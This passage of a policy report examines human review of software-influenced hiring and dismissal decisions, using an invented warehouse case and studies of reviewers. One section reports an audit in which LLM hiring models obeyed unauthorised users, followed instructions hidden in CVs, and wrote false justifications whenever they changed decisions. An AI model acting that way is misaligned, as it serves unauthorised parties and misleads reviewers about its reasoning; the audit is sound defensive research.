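The regulator now expects employers to provide the safeguards or to ensure meaningful human involvement in decisions about every candidate, not only the high scorers. A recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, profile, interview answers and CV before deciding meets the standard. Helping to design the scoring model doesn't count, because that happens long before anyone applies. If a thousand candidates score low for one position, offering the safeguards may well be cheaper than reviewing each of them.

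### How a human check can remove the right to a review

Under both the GDPR and the UK act, a rubber-stamped rejection is still solely automated, so a nominal human check should make no difference. But the employer is the first to judge whether its own check was more than nominal. If it tells a rejected applicant that a hiring manager reviewed her application, she can't easily find out that the manager spent four seconds on it. The GDPR requires employers to be able to demonstrate that they comply, but it has no equivalent of Colorado's presumption that a score influenced the manager who saw it. The applicant may have to persuade a regulator or a court to investigate before she gets the review, as drivers for Uber and Ola did in the Dutch courts.

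A genuine human check removes the right to a review even when the checker makes a mistake, which is also a problem in Colorado. If a careful manager misunderstands an applicant's foreign qualification, the applicant has no right to a review under Article 22 or the UK safeguards, but a British employee dismissed after a similar mistake can at least appeal under the Acas Code.

Italy's decree has the same side effect. It requires a person to make the final decision, so a dismissal that complies with it falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the worker loses that article's right to contest the decision. The Platform Work Directive also requires a person to decide on a deactivation, but it grants a review whenever software supported the decision, so workers keep their second-level review despite the stronger first-level check.

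An employer can voluntarily follow the directive's approach by offering a review of any adverse decision that software influenced, without first asking whether the human check was meaningful. This would mean more reviews, but it would protect the employer if a regulator later decided that its managers had only been approving the software's scores.

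## What must happen in a review, step by step?

The laws described so far set deadlines and name some safeguards, but none gives a complete procedure for a review, so employers have to decide the rest. The procedure below has nine steps: notice and reasons, the request, suspension of the decision, the file, the assessment, the decision, the remedy, the record, and correction of the system. It draws on those laws, official guidance and researchers' proposals, but it has not been tested.

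One missing step can make the others useless. Stewart lists five ways a challenge to an algorithm fails. The person may never learn the reason for the decision, learn it but get no evidence to test it, have evidence but nowhere to take it, reach a reviewer who has no standard for deciding, or win but see nothing corrected.

This section uses one invented case to illustrate all nine steps. Elena packs orders in a warehouse. Software logs each item she scans and counts any gap longer than ten minutes as idle time. Her score is the percentage of her working time that was not idle, and the software recommends dismissal when the four-week average falls below 88. Elena's average is 85, and her manager accepts the recommendation and dismisses her. Elena has diabetes, and the company had approved two 20-minute medical breaks in each shift, but the software counted them as idle time.

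### Notice and reasons

The employer should tell Elena that software influenced the decision, what her manager did with the output, and why the result went against her. Privacy International, a campaign group, wants companies to label every management decision as fully automated, supported by an algorithm or made without one, and to state who did what, when, and on what information. It also asks companies to give figures in their reasons, such as how many deliveries a courier made on a given date and how many the company expected, instead of just saying the courier was slow.

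Elena can do little with a letter saying that her productivity was below standard. A more useful letter would say that from 2 to 27 March she averaged 85 against a required 88, and that the software counted 67 minutes of her average 450-minute shift as idle, mostly around 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. She would immediately see that the software had counted her breaks as idle time.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026, gives a similar example from hiring. An applicant who hears only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she hears that the employer credited her with four months of relevant experience when the minimum was twelve, she can dispute the count, how the employer applied the minimum, or its conclusion. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a score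 from the employer's reasons for acting on it. Elena needs to know both, because her manager could have decided to keep her despite the score.

A legal duty to give reasons doesn't guarantee useful ones. EU law requires online platforms to tell users why they restricted a post or an account. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined one such explanation from each of 25 platforms. In 18 of them, the free text did not say why the item broke the rule, and on a stricter reading the number was 24. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding before Brandes checked it. But employers that send thousands of rejections will also be tempted to use stock wording.

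### The request

The notice should also explain how to ask for a review. *Explaining Decisions Made With AI*, a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), describes six kinds of explanation that an organisation may need to give: the reasons for a decision, the people responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on people. The explanation of who is responsible includes whom to contact for a human review, how long the review will take, what the reviewer will consider and how the reviewer will present the result. The contact can be a team instead of a named person.

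People who don't get this information may give up. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites Myers West's survey of social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how to, and some did not expect a reply.

Elena should be able to write "the software counted my medical breaks", attach the approval letter and ask to speak to the reviewer. The employer shouldn't require her to prove an error at this stage, because she hasn't seen the data yet. Any deadline for her request should run from the day she receives usable reasons. Otherwise an employer could send a vague letter and let the time run out while she tries to work out what it means.

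### Suspending the decision

A dismissal does much of its harm before anyone reviews it. Elena loses her pay, and once the warehouse has hired a replacement, it has a reason to let the decision stand. The employer should therefore postpone the dismissal until the review ends, or at least keep paying her. Contestability's comment proposes protection against avoidable harm during a review, but does not describe this as existing law. In the invented case, the company had dismissed Elena with immediate effect. When it receives her request nine days later, it starts paying her again but does not return her to work.

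Sometimes it would be wrong to suspend a decision during its review. A platform can't reasonably leave a driver on the road while it investigates a report of assault, so it has to make the review faster instead. When a driver can't get into his account because his photo failed an automated identity check, Privacy International suggests letting him prove his identity in another way. That could take minutes and might make a review unnecessary.

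### Assembling the file

A reviewer who receives only the score and the dismissal letter can do little except agree with them. The file needs seven things.

| Contents | In Elena's file | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Her scan log, shift times and break codes | Nobody can find an error in the data |
| Output | The original score of 85 and the recommendation | The reviewer has nothing to compare a new calculation with |
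| Software version and settings | Version 4.2, installed on 27 February, with the ten-minute rule | The reviewer may test software that has since changed |
| Cut-off | 88, averaged over four weeks | The reviewer can't see how close the case was |
| Known limits | The vendor's warning that the score does not measure the quality of packing | The reviewer may read too much into the score |
| What the first decision-maker saw | A dashboard with her score in red and no information about breaks | Nobody can tell whether the manager ignored the evidence or never had it |
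| The person's own evidence | The approval letter and her account of her shifts | The file holds only the employer's side |

The original output matters because a new run may not reproduce it. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026), an investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts. A reviewer who reran such a tool and got a passing score would not know whether the first result was a mistake.

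Employers often omit what the manager saw from their records. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, recommend recording how a system presents information to its users, as well as its inputs, outputs and versions. They insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. For example, a policy requiring managers to check the leave calendar before a dismissal does not show that Elena's manager checked it.

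The same paper warns against keeping everything. A reviewer who gets thousands of pages of system logs may miss the one that matters, and a large store of personal data is dangerous if it leaks. It is better to decide in advance which records a reviewer will need.

Elena should get a copy of the file, with other employees' personal data removed, and time to comment on it, because she is most likely to notice what is missing.

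### Assessing the evidence before the score

The order of work matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A later section covers the evidence for it. To limit it, a colleague who assembles the file should keep the score and the recommendation in a separate folder. The reviewer then works in three stages:

1. He reads the primary evidence and writes down a provisional conclusion.
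2. He opens the score.
3. He explains any difference between the two.

In Elena's case the primary evidence is the scan log, the shift record, the approval letter, her account and her supervisor's notes. The log shows 67 minutes of gaps in an average shift, and 40 of them match her approved breaks. The reviewer subtracts those 40 minutes from both her idle time and her working time, which leaves 27 idle minutes out of 410, so she was active for 93% of the time. He finds no other complaint about her work and writes that the evidence doesn't support a dismissal. Then he opens the score of 85 and sees that the software divided the same 383 active minutes by 450, so the breaks account for the whole difference.

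If he had started with the software's summary, he would have found 67 idle minutes and a score of 85, which are consistent. This is a danger in California's new rule on corroborating dismissals. According to The National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions*, a manager may corroborate a score with the same data that produced it, or with other material such as evaluations and work product. Checking Elena's score against the same data could easily have confirmed the mistake.

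The separate folder protects the review only partly, because the reviewer already knows that the company dismissed Elena, and her request will probably mention the score. The folder works better in hiring, where a colleague can mix rejected and successful applications so that the reviewer doesn't know which is which.

If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the score and nobody can explain why, the employer shouldn't dismiss someone based on that score when the other evidence contradicts it. If the two agree, the reviewer should check that his evidence was really separate from the score, since a supervisor who writes "low productivity" in her notes may have copied it from the dashboard.

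### Four kinds of error

A reviewer who finds that a score is wrong, or that it led to a wrong decision, also has to find out why, because each kind of error needs a different response. Any of the four kinds of error could have produced Elena's 40 minutes.

| Kind of error | How it could have happened to Elena | How to check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Nobody entered her approved breaks | Compare the inputs with the original documents | Correct the data and recalculate |
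| Malfunctioning software | The software received the break codes but ignored them | Run an example with a known answer | Set the score aside, repair the fault and find who else it affected |
| Software that measures the wrong thing | The designers chose to treat every pause as idleness | Ask what the score measures and whether the job requires it | Decide on other evidence, and change or drop the measure |
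| Sound output, wrongly applied | The score correctly counted all pauses for planning shifts, but the manager used it to judge her effort | Compare the purpose of the output with the use the manager made of it | Change the decision and retrain the manager |

In the invented case, the break codes are in the data. The reviewer asks a technician to run a test shift with one coded 20-minute break. Version 4.2 counts the break as idle time, which the previous version did not do. This is a malfunction, and it began on 27 February.

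Employers will be tempted to treat every error as a data error, because data errors are the easiest to fix. If the company had only entered a new score for Elena, the software would have kept miscounting her breaks.

A wrong measure is the hardest error to detect, because the data are correct and the software does what its designers intended. In the exercise in Leslie and Briggs's workbook, an imaginary company receives hundreds of applications for each vacancy and wants a tool to decide whom to interview. It plans to train the tool on more than 6,000 applications from the past five years. The possible inputs include salary preference, race, gender and whether someone in the company referred the applicant. Such a tool could easily learn to predict whom the company used to choose rather than who does the job well. If it rejected an applicant for lacking a referral, rerunning it would produce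 the same score, and a reviewer could help her only by looking at her skills.

*Humanless Resources?* contains a real example that looks similar. The platforms scored generic CVs written by AI above CVs written by people, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. Anyone reviewing a rejection there would have to consider whether the score measured suitability for the job or writing style.

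More than one error can affect the same person, so after correcting the data, the reviewer should still ask whether the score was a sensible basis for the decision.

### The decision and its reasons

The reviewer's letter should give the outcome, list the evidence he considered, answer Elena's main points and explain why his conclusion differs from the score. If he upholds a dismissal, he should also tell her where she can take her case next. Without reasons, neither she nor a tribunal can tell whether he reviewed the case carefully or merely signed the decision.

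The reviewer should also keep to the original allegation. Brandes describes a rule in American courts that lets a government agency elaborate on its original reason for a decision but not defend the decision with a new one. The rule doesn't bind private employers, but the principle suits them. Suppose the reviewer accepted that the breaks explained Elena's score and then upheld the dismissal because she had mislabelled some parcels. She would have lost her job over something she never had a chance to answer. If the company is worried about the parcels, it should start a new disciplinary process.

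### The remedy

In Elena's case, the reviewer cancels the dismissal. The company pays her for the nine days before her request, returns her to her old shift and removes the dismissal from her personnel record. It also has to replace the score, because the software averages over four weeks and the uncorrected March figures could make it recommend her dismissal again in April. Stewart gives the example of a bureau that admits an error but never updates its record.

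A corrected score doesn't always lead to a full reversal. If Elena's correct score had been 87, she would still have been just below the cut-off. The reviewer would then have to decide whether dismissal was proportionate, and might replace it with a warning or more training.

Legal remedies vary so much that the employer's own remedy can matter a great deal. Legal 500 reports that a dismissal in breach of Italy's human-decision rule is void, but The National Law Review says employees can't claim lost wages for a breach of California's new act. A Californian in Elena's position would get her nine days' pay only if the company chose to pay it or she successfully sued under another law.

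### The record

The reviewer should write the record when he decides. Brandes argues that even an accurate account written later is of limited use, because a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. On this view, a sufficient record must be true and let a reader explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Employers tend to forget the limits. Elena's record establishes that her March score was wrong, but not that all her future work will be satisfactory or that the software is wrong about her colleagues.

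A form can have every necessary field and still produce an incomplete or false record. Brandes had earlier designed a standard file format for such records, and found that it accepted one with nothing entered for the claim, the rule, the limits or the route of challenge. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisation thought it was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Automatic timestamps give some protection because they can show, for example, that the reviewer saved a provisional conclusion before opening the score.

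Elena's record includes medical information, so few people should have access to it. The people who look for patterns across reviews need to know the kind of error, the software version and the outcome, but not her diagnosis.

### Correcting the system

The last step is to look for other people the same fault has harmed. The company searches for everyone who has had a medical break code since 27 February and finds 14 other employees. Two have received warnings and one has lost his job. The company recalculates all 14 scores and reopens those three decisions without waiting for anyone to ask. It also stops using the score for people with break codes until the vendor has repaired the software and the test shift produces the right result.

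The kind of error determines how widely to search for others. If a clerk had forgotten to enter Elena's breaks, the company would check that clerk's other entries. If the software measured the wrong thing, everyone it had scored could be affected, and no repair would help. Cobbe and colleagues describe review as a cycle in which each investigation leads to changes in the system and then to new checks.

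### When someone else already has the job

Suppose that Thornhill's applicant, who was recorded as having four months of experience, actually had fourteen, and the screening tool had misread a date on her CV. She asks for a review, but by the time the reviewer finds the mistake, another person has started the job. The notice, the file and the order of work stay much the same as before, but suspension and remedy change.

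Suspension matters more here than it does for Elena, because the employer may never be able to give the job back. The employer can wait a few days between sending rejections and filling its interview places, or keep one place free for successful reviews. It can also look for errors before it rejects anyone, for example with the re-scoring tool in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. That tool estimates how many points an applicant lost because of the suspected proxies. An applicant who received that estimate would have something specific to dispute.

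After the employer has filled the vacancy, it usually can't remove the new employee, who did nothing wrong. The reviewer also can't know whether the applicant would have got the job, since that depended on the other candidates and on an interview that never took place. He can establish only that she should have reached the next stage. The remedy should therefore be an interview for the next comparable vacancy, without another pass through the screening tool. A warehouse that hires every week can offer this almost immediately, but a museum with one curator may not have a comparable vacancy for ten years. The museum can do little beyond admitting the mistake and, if the rejection was unlawful, paying compensation.

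Even then, the employer should correct her data and any stored score, or it may reject her again for the same reason. It should also check other CVs whose dates the tool might have misread, because some of those applicants may still be in time for a different vacancy.

Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment seemed to want re-review partly for its own sake, so a review may have some value even when it can't get an applicant the job. I would not rely on this too much, because an applicant who spends an evening gathering evidence will probably want more than a fair hearing.

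### Can AI hiring systems support such a review?

Many newer hiring tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read CVs. A reviewer needs these tools to let authorised people change a result and to record the reasons for it. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an audit published in November, tested both.

Researchers wrote job descriptions for 14 roles in India, including software, legal and medical jobs. For each role, they created one CV that met all the requirements and 14 variants with up to three required qualifications removed or up to three preferred ones added. Four models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, each evaluated all 210 CVs 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

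Scores reflected missing qualifications more consistently than shortlisting decisions did. When the CV lost three required qualifications, every model gave it a lower score out of 100 in at least 93% of the roles. When the models had to choose between shortlisting and rejecting, they shortlisted the weaker CV less often in only 14% to 86% of the roles, depending on the model. One model cut a software engineer's average score from 72 to 59.5 and still shortlisted the CV every time, so a reviewer who had only the shortlisting decision would have missed the change. The cut-off score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. A CV that scored 60 could therefore be one that one model would shortlist and another would reject, which is a good reason to keep the model's name and version in the file.

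To test intervention, Roy and colleagues had users ask the models to waive a requirement or change a result. When the system had a hiring rule but didn't specify who could change it, the models complied with an unauthorised user about 65% of the time. Clear permissions reduced this to 6%, and marking the user's text to separate it from the system's instructions reduced it to about 1%. With both controls, three of the four models carried out every authorised request. Such a system can therefore allow legitimate corrections and refuse most unauthorised ones. Instructions hidden in CVs were harder to stop, and one model continued to follow them despite a protection that worked well for other models.

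The findings on records are more worrying. Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 cases in which someone tried to get a model to change its original decision. The decision changed in 93 of them, and in all 93 the written justification had a new problem, such as stating that a candidate met a requirement when the CV showed otherwise. Among the 2,098 cases in which the decision held, only 8 had a new problem in the justification. The justifications were therefore least reliable in the cases where a reviewer would most need them. A reviewer who read only the model's reasons might find a file that looked complete and conclude that the candidate was qualified.

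Roy and colleagues conclude that the record should keep the CV, the assessment of each qualification, any authorised exception and the final decision separate. If a manager waives a degree requirement, for example, the record should show an exception and not suggest that the candidate has a degree. They used artificial CVs and no human reviewers, and they leave open whether better records would help people catch more errors. They also say that the surrounding application, not the model, should verify who is making a request and enforce permissions. An employer should also store its log of exceptions in that application, where the model can't rewrite it.

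## Who should carry out the review?

Elena's reviewer had to be free to disagree with her manager and able to cancel the dismissal. He also had to know enough about warehouse work to judge her breaks fairly and have a way to get the software tested. Few employers have anyone who meets all these conditions, so most have to decide which weakness to accept and how to make up for it.

### Four requirements

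A reviewer needs independence from the first decision, authority to change it, knowledge of the job and an understanding of the software.

A reviewer is independent if she took no part in the first decision, does not report to anyone who did, and will not suffer for reversing it. If software influenced the decision, she should also have no stake in the software. A head of recruitment who bought a screening tool last year and promised that it would halve hiring times has a reason to conclude that it works.

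The reviewer has authority if she can change the result without the first manager's agreement. Her authority must also cover the remedy. If she can cancel a dismissal but has to ask the manager's department for the lost wages, she will probably end up negotiating.

The reviewer needs to know the job so that she can judge the primary evidence. For example, twelve late deliveries in a month might be poor work on a city route but good work on a mountain road in January. She also needs to know what the software's output measures, what data it uses and how it tends to go wrong. She doesn't need to be able to program, but she needs someone who will run a test when she asks.

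Legal definitions tend not to require an independent reviewer. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma et al., 2025) describes human intervention under the GDPR as input from someone with the competence and authority to change an algorithm's output. The manager who made the decision could fit this description, and could also fit the definition in Colorado's act.

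Few people meet all four requirements because they conflict. People who know the job well tend to work near the manager who made the decision. Senior managers have the authority, but they may have set the target that the software enforces. The people who understand the software best usually built it, bought it or approved it. Outsiders have none of these ties, but they know little about the job at first and can change the result only if the employer or the law allows it.

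### How the candidates compare

These ratings are judgements about a typical employer, and a particular company could do better or worse.

| Reviewer | Independence | Authority | Knowledge of the job | Understanding of the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's manager | Weak | Strong | Good | Poor |
| Personnel specialist | Moderate | Often only advisory | General | Moderate |
| Peer panel | Good | Strong if its vote binds the employer | Strong | Poor |
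| Joint panel of management and worker representatives | Good | Strong if its vote binds the employer | Strong | Poor, unless one side brings an expert |
| Data protection officer | Strong | None | Poor | Good on the data, weaker on the model |
| Ombuds | Strong | None | Poor | Poor |
| Software vendor | Weak | Over the score only | Poor | Strong |
| Outside arbitrator | Strong | Strong within the agreed rules | Poor at first | Poor at first |

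**The manager's manager** is the usual choice. She can act within days, already has the power to reverse the decision, and knows what the job involves. But she may have appointed the manager and may depend on him. At EE, the manager who heard the appeal repeated the first manager's mistake. A manager of the same rank from another site avoids most of these problems but knows the job slightly less well.

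**A personnel specialist** sees cases from the whole company and might notice that three departments have had the same odd score. She also knows discrimination law better than most managers do. For a rejected applicant, a recruiter from another team may be the only realistic reviewer. But personnel departments often buy the software and advise managers before a dismissal. An employer that uses a specialist should choose one who did neither and give her the power to decide, not only to recommend.

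**A peer panel** consists of colleagues who know the work from doing it. TRW's panels could reinstate people with back pay, so colleagues can hold real authority. But the panellists would need training in both the software and company policy, and someone like Elena may not want five colleagues to read about her diabetes. Peer panels also don't work for applicants, who have no colleagues at the company yet.

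**A joint panel** has members from both management and the workforce, so each side can challenge the other's assumptions. Worker representatives may also know of other people with the same complaint. German law provides for a joint body that can settle some employee complaints. It has a neutral chair and equal numbers of members from the employer and the works council. Without a neutral chair, a joint panel can deadlock. The two sides may also trade cases, with the union giving up one member's weak appeal to win another's. Many workplaces have no elected worker representatives to serve on a panel.

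**A data protection officer** has unusual legal protection under the GDPR. The employer may not instruct her how to do her work or dismiss her for doing it. She can also examine how the company uses personal data, so she would be good at finding the wrong inputs behind a score. But her role is to advise and monitor. If she decided dismissals, she would have to monitor her own decisions, which is the kind of conflict of interest that the GDPR forbids. **An ombuds** has similar independence and also lacks the power to decide cases. Both are more useful as sources of evidence for the reviewer than as reviewers.

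**The software vendor** may be the only party that can rerun a score, as SAS was in Houston, and it can fix a fault for all its customers at once. It also has the worst conflict of interest, because admitting one error may invite claims from everyone the product has scored. The vendor knows little about the job and can't reinstate anyone. It should give test results to the reviewer, who should make the decision.

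**An outside arbitrator** is the most independent reviewer and can hear experts on both the job and the software. Arbitration is therefore best when someone stands to lose a long career, or when the parties disagree about whether a widely used score is valid. It is too slow and expensive for most rejected applicants. Where the employer alone arranges and pays for arbitration, the arbitrator may hope for repeat business and normally decides only whether the employer broke the law.

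### What employers, unions and regulators have proposed

Organisations disagree mainly about how independent of the employer the reviewer should be. In the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed, the Law Council of Australia wanted private companies to try to resolve disputes internally before referring them to an independent regulator. The Australian Library and Information Association argued that a fair outcome required an independent third party. Adobe warned that compulsory internal reviews could burden small businesses. The radiologists' professional college wanted existing medical complaints bodies to keep their role because they understood the field.

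National Australia Bank raised the less common objection that a person who remakes an algorithm's decision may introduce bias and reach a result nobody can reproduce. The objection has merit, but reproducibility doesn't make a decision correct, and an employer can reduce the problem by requiring the reviewer to write down the evidence and reasons.

American unions have mostly chosen outside arbitrators, although the Houston teachers' union sought the evidence rather than a new reviewer. Colorado's regulators focused on the reviewer's independence in their draft rules.

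### Algorithm review boards

Some organisations already have a committee of people who understand algorithms and may be tempted to send appeals to it. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science in 2023. Eight of their organisations had such a committee: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

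The boards' membership varied. The finance boards consisted of model risk officers, who consulted data scientists when necessary. One health board had to include a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, and another brought in specialists in ethics, privacy, security and law. Some boards examined every algorithm, while others only read the documentation. Five could stop an algorithm from going into use, and three could only advise. A finance board might approve a low-risk model almost instantly and take up to a month to review a complex one, but one health organisation's process could take more than a year.

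These boards decide whether an organisation should use a system, not whether its decision about one person was correct. A board might reasonably approve a screening tool that is right 95% of the time. An applicant in the other 5% needs someone to open her file, listen to her and change her result within weeks, before the job is filled. A board that meets quarterly to read technical reports is poorly placed to do that. It may also not be independent, because a finding that the tool malfunctioned would reflect badly on the members who approved it.

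A reviewer who finds a fault does need such a board, because she can reinstate Elena but probably can't withdraw version 4.2 from every warehouse. A board with the power to stop an algorithm could do so if it received the results of individual reviews. Those results would also give boards a better measure of their own work. Nearly all the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed struggled to define success, and those who measured anything mostly counted reviews, approvals and registered tools.

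### Could a second AI do it?

An AI reviewer could reread a thousand rejected applications in the time a recruiter needs for one, without getting tired. Current models are also accurate at some kinds of judging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave three models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) pairs of AI-written answers and asked which was better. Each model agreed with the trusted answer on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from a standard test, but average agreement was only 71% on 300 pairs from a second dataset. Choosing between two answers is also a much narrower task than deciding an employment appeal, where the reviewer may have to find missing evidence and question a witness.

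The more serious problem is that the models make the same mistakes. On the standard test, they shared errors 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Suppose a second model reviews applicants whom the first wrongly rejected. If each model is wrong 8% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, the second will repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 8% if their errors were unrelated.

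Adding more models helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller, downloadable models were equivalent to just 3.5, even though their correlation was only 0.21. An employer that tells an applicant "three separate AI systems confirmed your rejection" would therefore be giving her much weaker evidence than three independent reviews would provide.

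Shared errors also appear in hiring tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The models tended to rate the same résumés too high or too low compared with the human ratings, and this tendency was stronger among the more accurate models. In a simulation, 20 employers each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random choices would have left out about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been weak, so error may not explain the whole gap. But when one model misjudges an applicant, another is unlikely to correct the mistake.

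Using a different kind of AI may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two cheaper, faster systems that also judge work against set criteria. Even at high effort, the language models also made nearly all of the confident errors that one of the two systems made. Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of the overlap.

Models can also favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) had several models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. The major models favoured their own versions over the human ones, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% after controlling for quality. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.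 Telling the models to ignore who had written a résumé, or combining them with smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%. The models date from the GPT-4o era, so the size of the effect may have changed. The same bias could affect a review if an applicant writes her appeal with the model the employer uses, or if a model reviews reasons it wrote.

The reviewer should also be someone who can answer for the result. A tribunal can question a manager about why she upheld a dismissal, and her employer can retrain or replace her if she reviews carelessly. If an AI upholds the dismissal, the employer still has to find a person to defend it, and that person will be defending reasoning that nobody in the company did. For now, the law mostly settles the question in favor of a human reviewer, because the GDPR's safeguards call for human intervention and Colorado's adopted rules bar AI from the review.

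AI could still help people who never ask for a review. An employer could run a second model over all its rejections and have a recruiter check the cases where the two models disagree. It should choose a second model whose errors differ from the first one's, even if that model is less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller ones. However, the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time, so the recruiter would get many false alarms. Agreement between the models should never count as a completed review, and a person should still review the case of anyone who asks.

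### Which reviewers do affected people consider fair?

Early experiments suggested that who reviewed a decision mattered less than the chance to appeal it. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of a 2022 study by Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso, rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who carried it out.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 people read about Kim, an imaginary customer whose bank had refused a loan. Versions of the story differed in whether they included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. The right to contest made the procedure seem much fairer, while human oversight made no detectable difference. Participants still doubted that Kim had a voice, rating it −1.84 on a scale from −3 to 3 without an appeal and −0.81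 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal.

The newer studies give people a larger role in the decision and find larger effects. In a 2025 study, Yurrita and colleagues told 223 participants about a city that used software to detect illegal holiday lets. In one version the software decided alone, and in the other an official assessed each case it flagged and made the final decision. Participants rated the official higher than the software alone on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ratings of ability and integrity predicted whether they thought the process was fair, but ratings of benevolence did not. The human in the 2023 study only checked cases in which the software was unsure, which may explain why human involvement did so little to improve participants' opinion of the bank. For employers, this suggests that a review will seem fairer if the reviewer is competent and visibly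 makes the decision than if the reviewer is sympathetic but only supervises, although the participants were judging a first-level decision by a city.

People may also prefer human reviewers because they hope to persuade them. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) reports an online study in which people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because they could influence her and make sure she understood. Elena should therefore be able to speak to her reviewer. But a reviewer who is easy to influence will also favour people who argue well, and they are not always the people the software has misjudged.

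In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, job seekers valued human involvement in the decision about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. They valued re-review no less when a human had already been involved, and possibly slightly more, although the increase depended on the statistical method. An employer should not assume that a human check at the first level will satisfy people who want a second review.

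The same experiment shows why job seekers' views of a system's fairness are an unreliable guide to how well it protects them. In one system, AI made suggestions and a human decided. In the other, AI screened applicants and a human chose among those who passed. Only the first system would show a human the applications that the AI recommended rejecting, but job seekers preferred it by just 3 percentage points. This difference did not grow when the AI made more mistakes.

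All these experiments dealt mainly with people and software, not with the choice between different human reviewers. Evidence from TRW is more informative about that choice. Few of its white-collar staff chose a panel of colleagues over an outside mediator.

### One reviewer or two?

Since few people understand both the job and the software, an employer could appoint two reviewers, one who knows the job and one who knows the software. The nearest evidence comes from Hadley and colleagues, who interviewed people about whether a board or a single official should approve algorithms. Interviewees said that a single official could decide quickly and was clearly responsible, but they also mentioned narrow knowledge, too much work, conflicts of interest, the influence of one personality and disruption when the person left. These are opinions about approving systems rather than reviewing individual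 employment decisions, and the study did not measure how many errors each arrangement caught.

Elena's case shows what each expert contributes. A manager from another warehouse, working alone, could have saved her job, because the scan log and the approval letter were enough to explain the missing minutes. But he would not have known that version 4.2 had started to ignore break codes, so the 14 other employees might never have heard about the malfunction. A software expert working alone would have found it. But if the designers had meant to count every pause as idleness, the test would have shown the software working as intended, and the expert might have upheld the dismissal.

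Two reviewers cost more than one and can be slower. Each may also rely on the other. The job expert may assume that a technical check has settled the case, and the software expert may assume that the manager had other reasons for the dismissal. The employer should therefore make the job expert responsible for the decision and have the software expert report in writing what he tested, what he found and what he could not test. The software expert should not have chosen or configured the tool, because the review would then not be independent.

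Many cases will not need the software expert. If an applicant can show that her file lists the wrong qualification, one reviewer can correct it and reassess her. The expert should join when a score conflicts with the other evidence and nobody can explain why, when the person disputes what the software measures, or when several people report the same problem. He should also spot-check cases that a single reviewer handled, because a reviewer who doesn't understand the software may not realise when she needs help.

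A company with six employees may have neither expert, and its owner probably made the first decision. The company could pay an outside personnel consultant to decide the occasional appeal, promise in writing to accept her decision, and require the vendor to agree in advance to run tests for her. She would still depend on the vendor's account of its own product, so if the tests don't explain the score, she should decide without using the score.

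## Do second reviewers correct the errors of software?

Second reviewers correct some errors, miss many others and occasionally change a correct decision to a wrong one. In most studies, including the main hiring experiments, one person sees an AI recommendation and then makes the first decision, which is simpler than a second-level review. The best evidence on second reviewers of finished decisions comes from breast cancer screening, where radiologists routinely check each other's work and later tests show who was right.

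### Hiring experiments on the first check

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose applicants for interview. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. Four of the applicants were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who rejected the unqualified applicant therefore had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations to control its bias.

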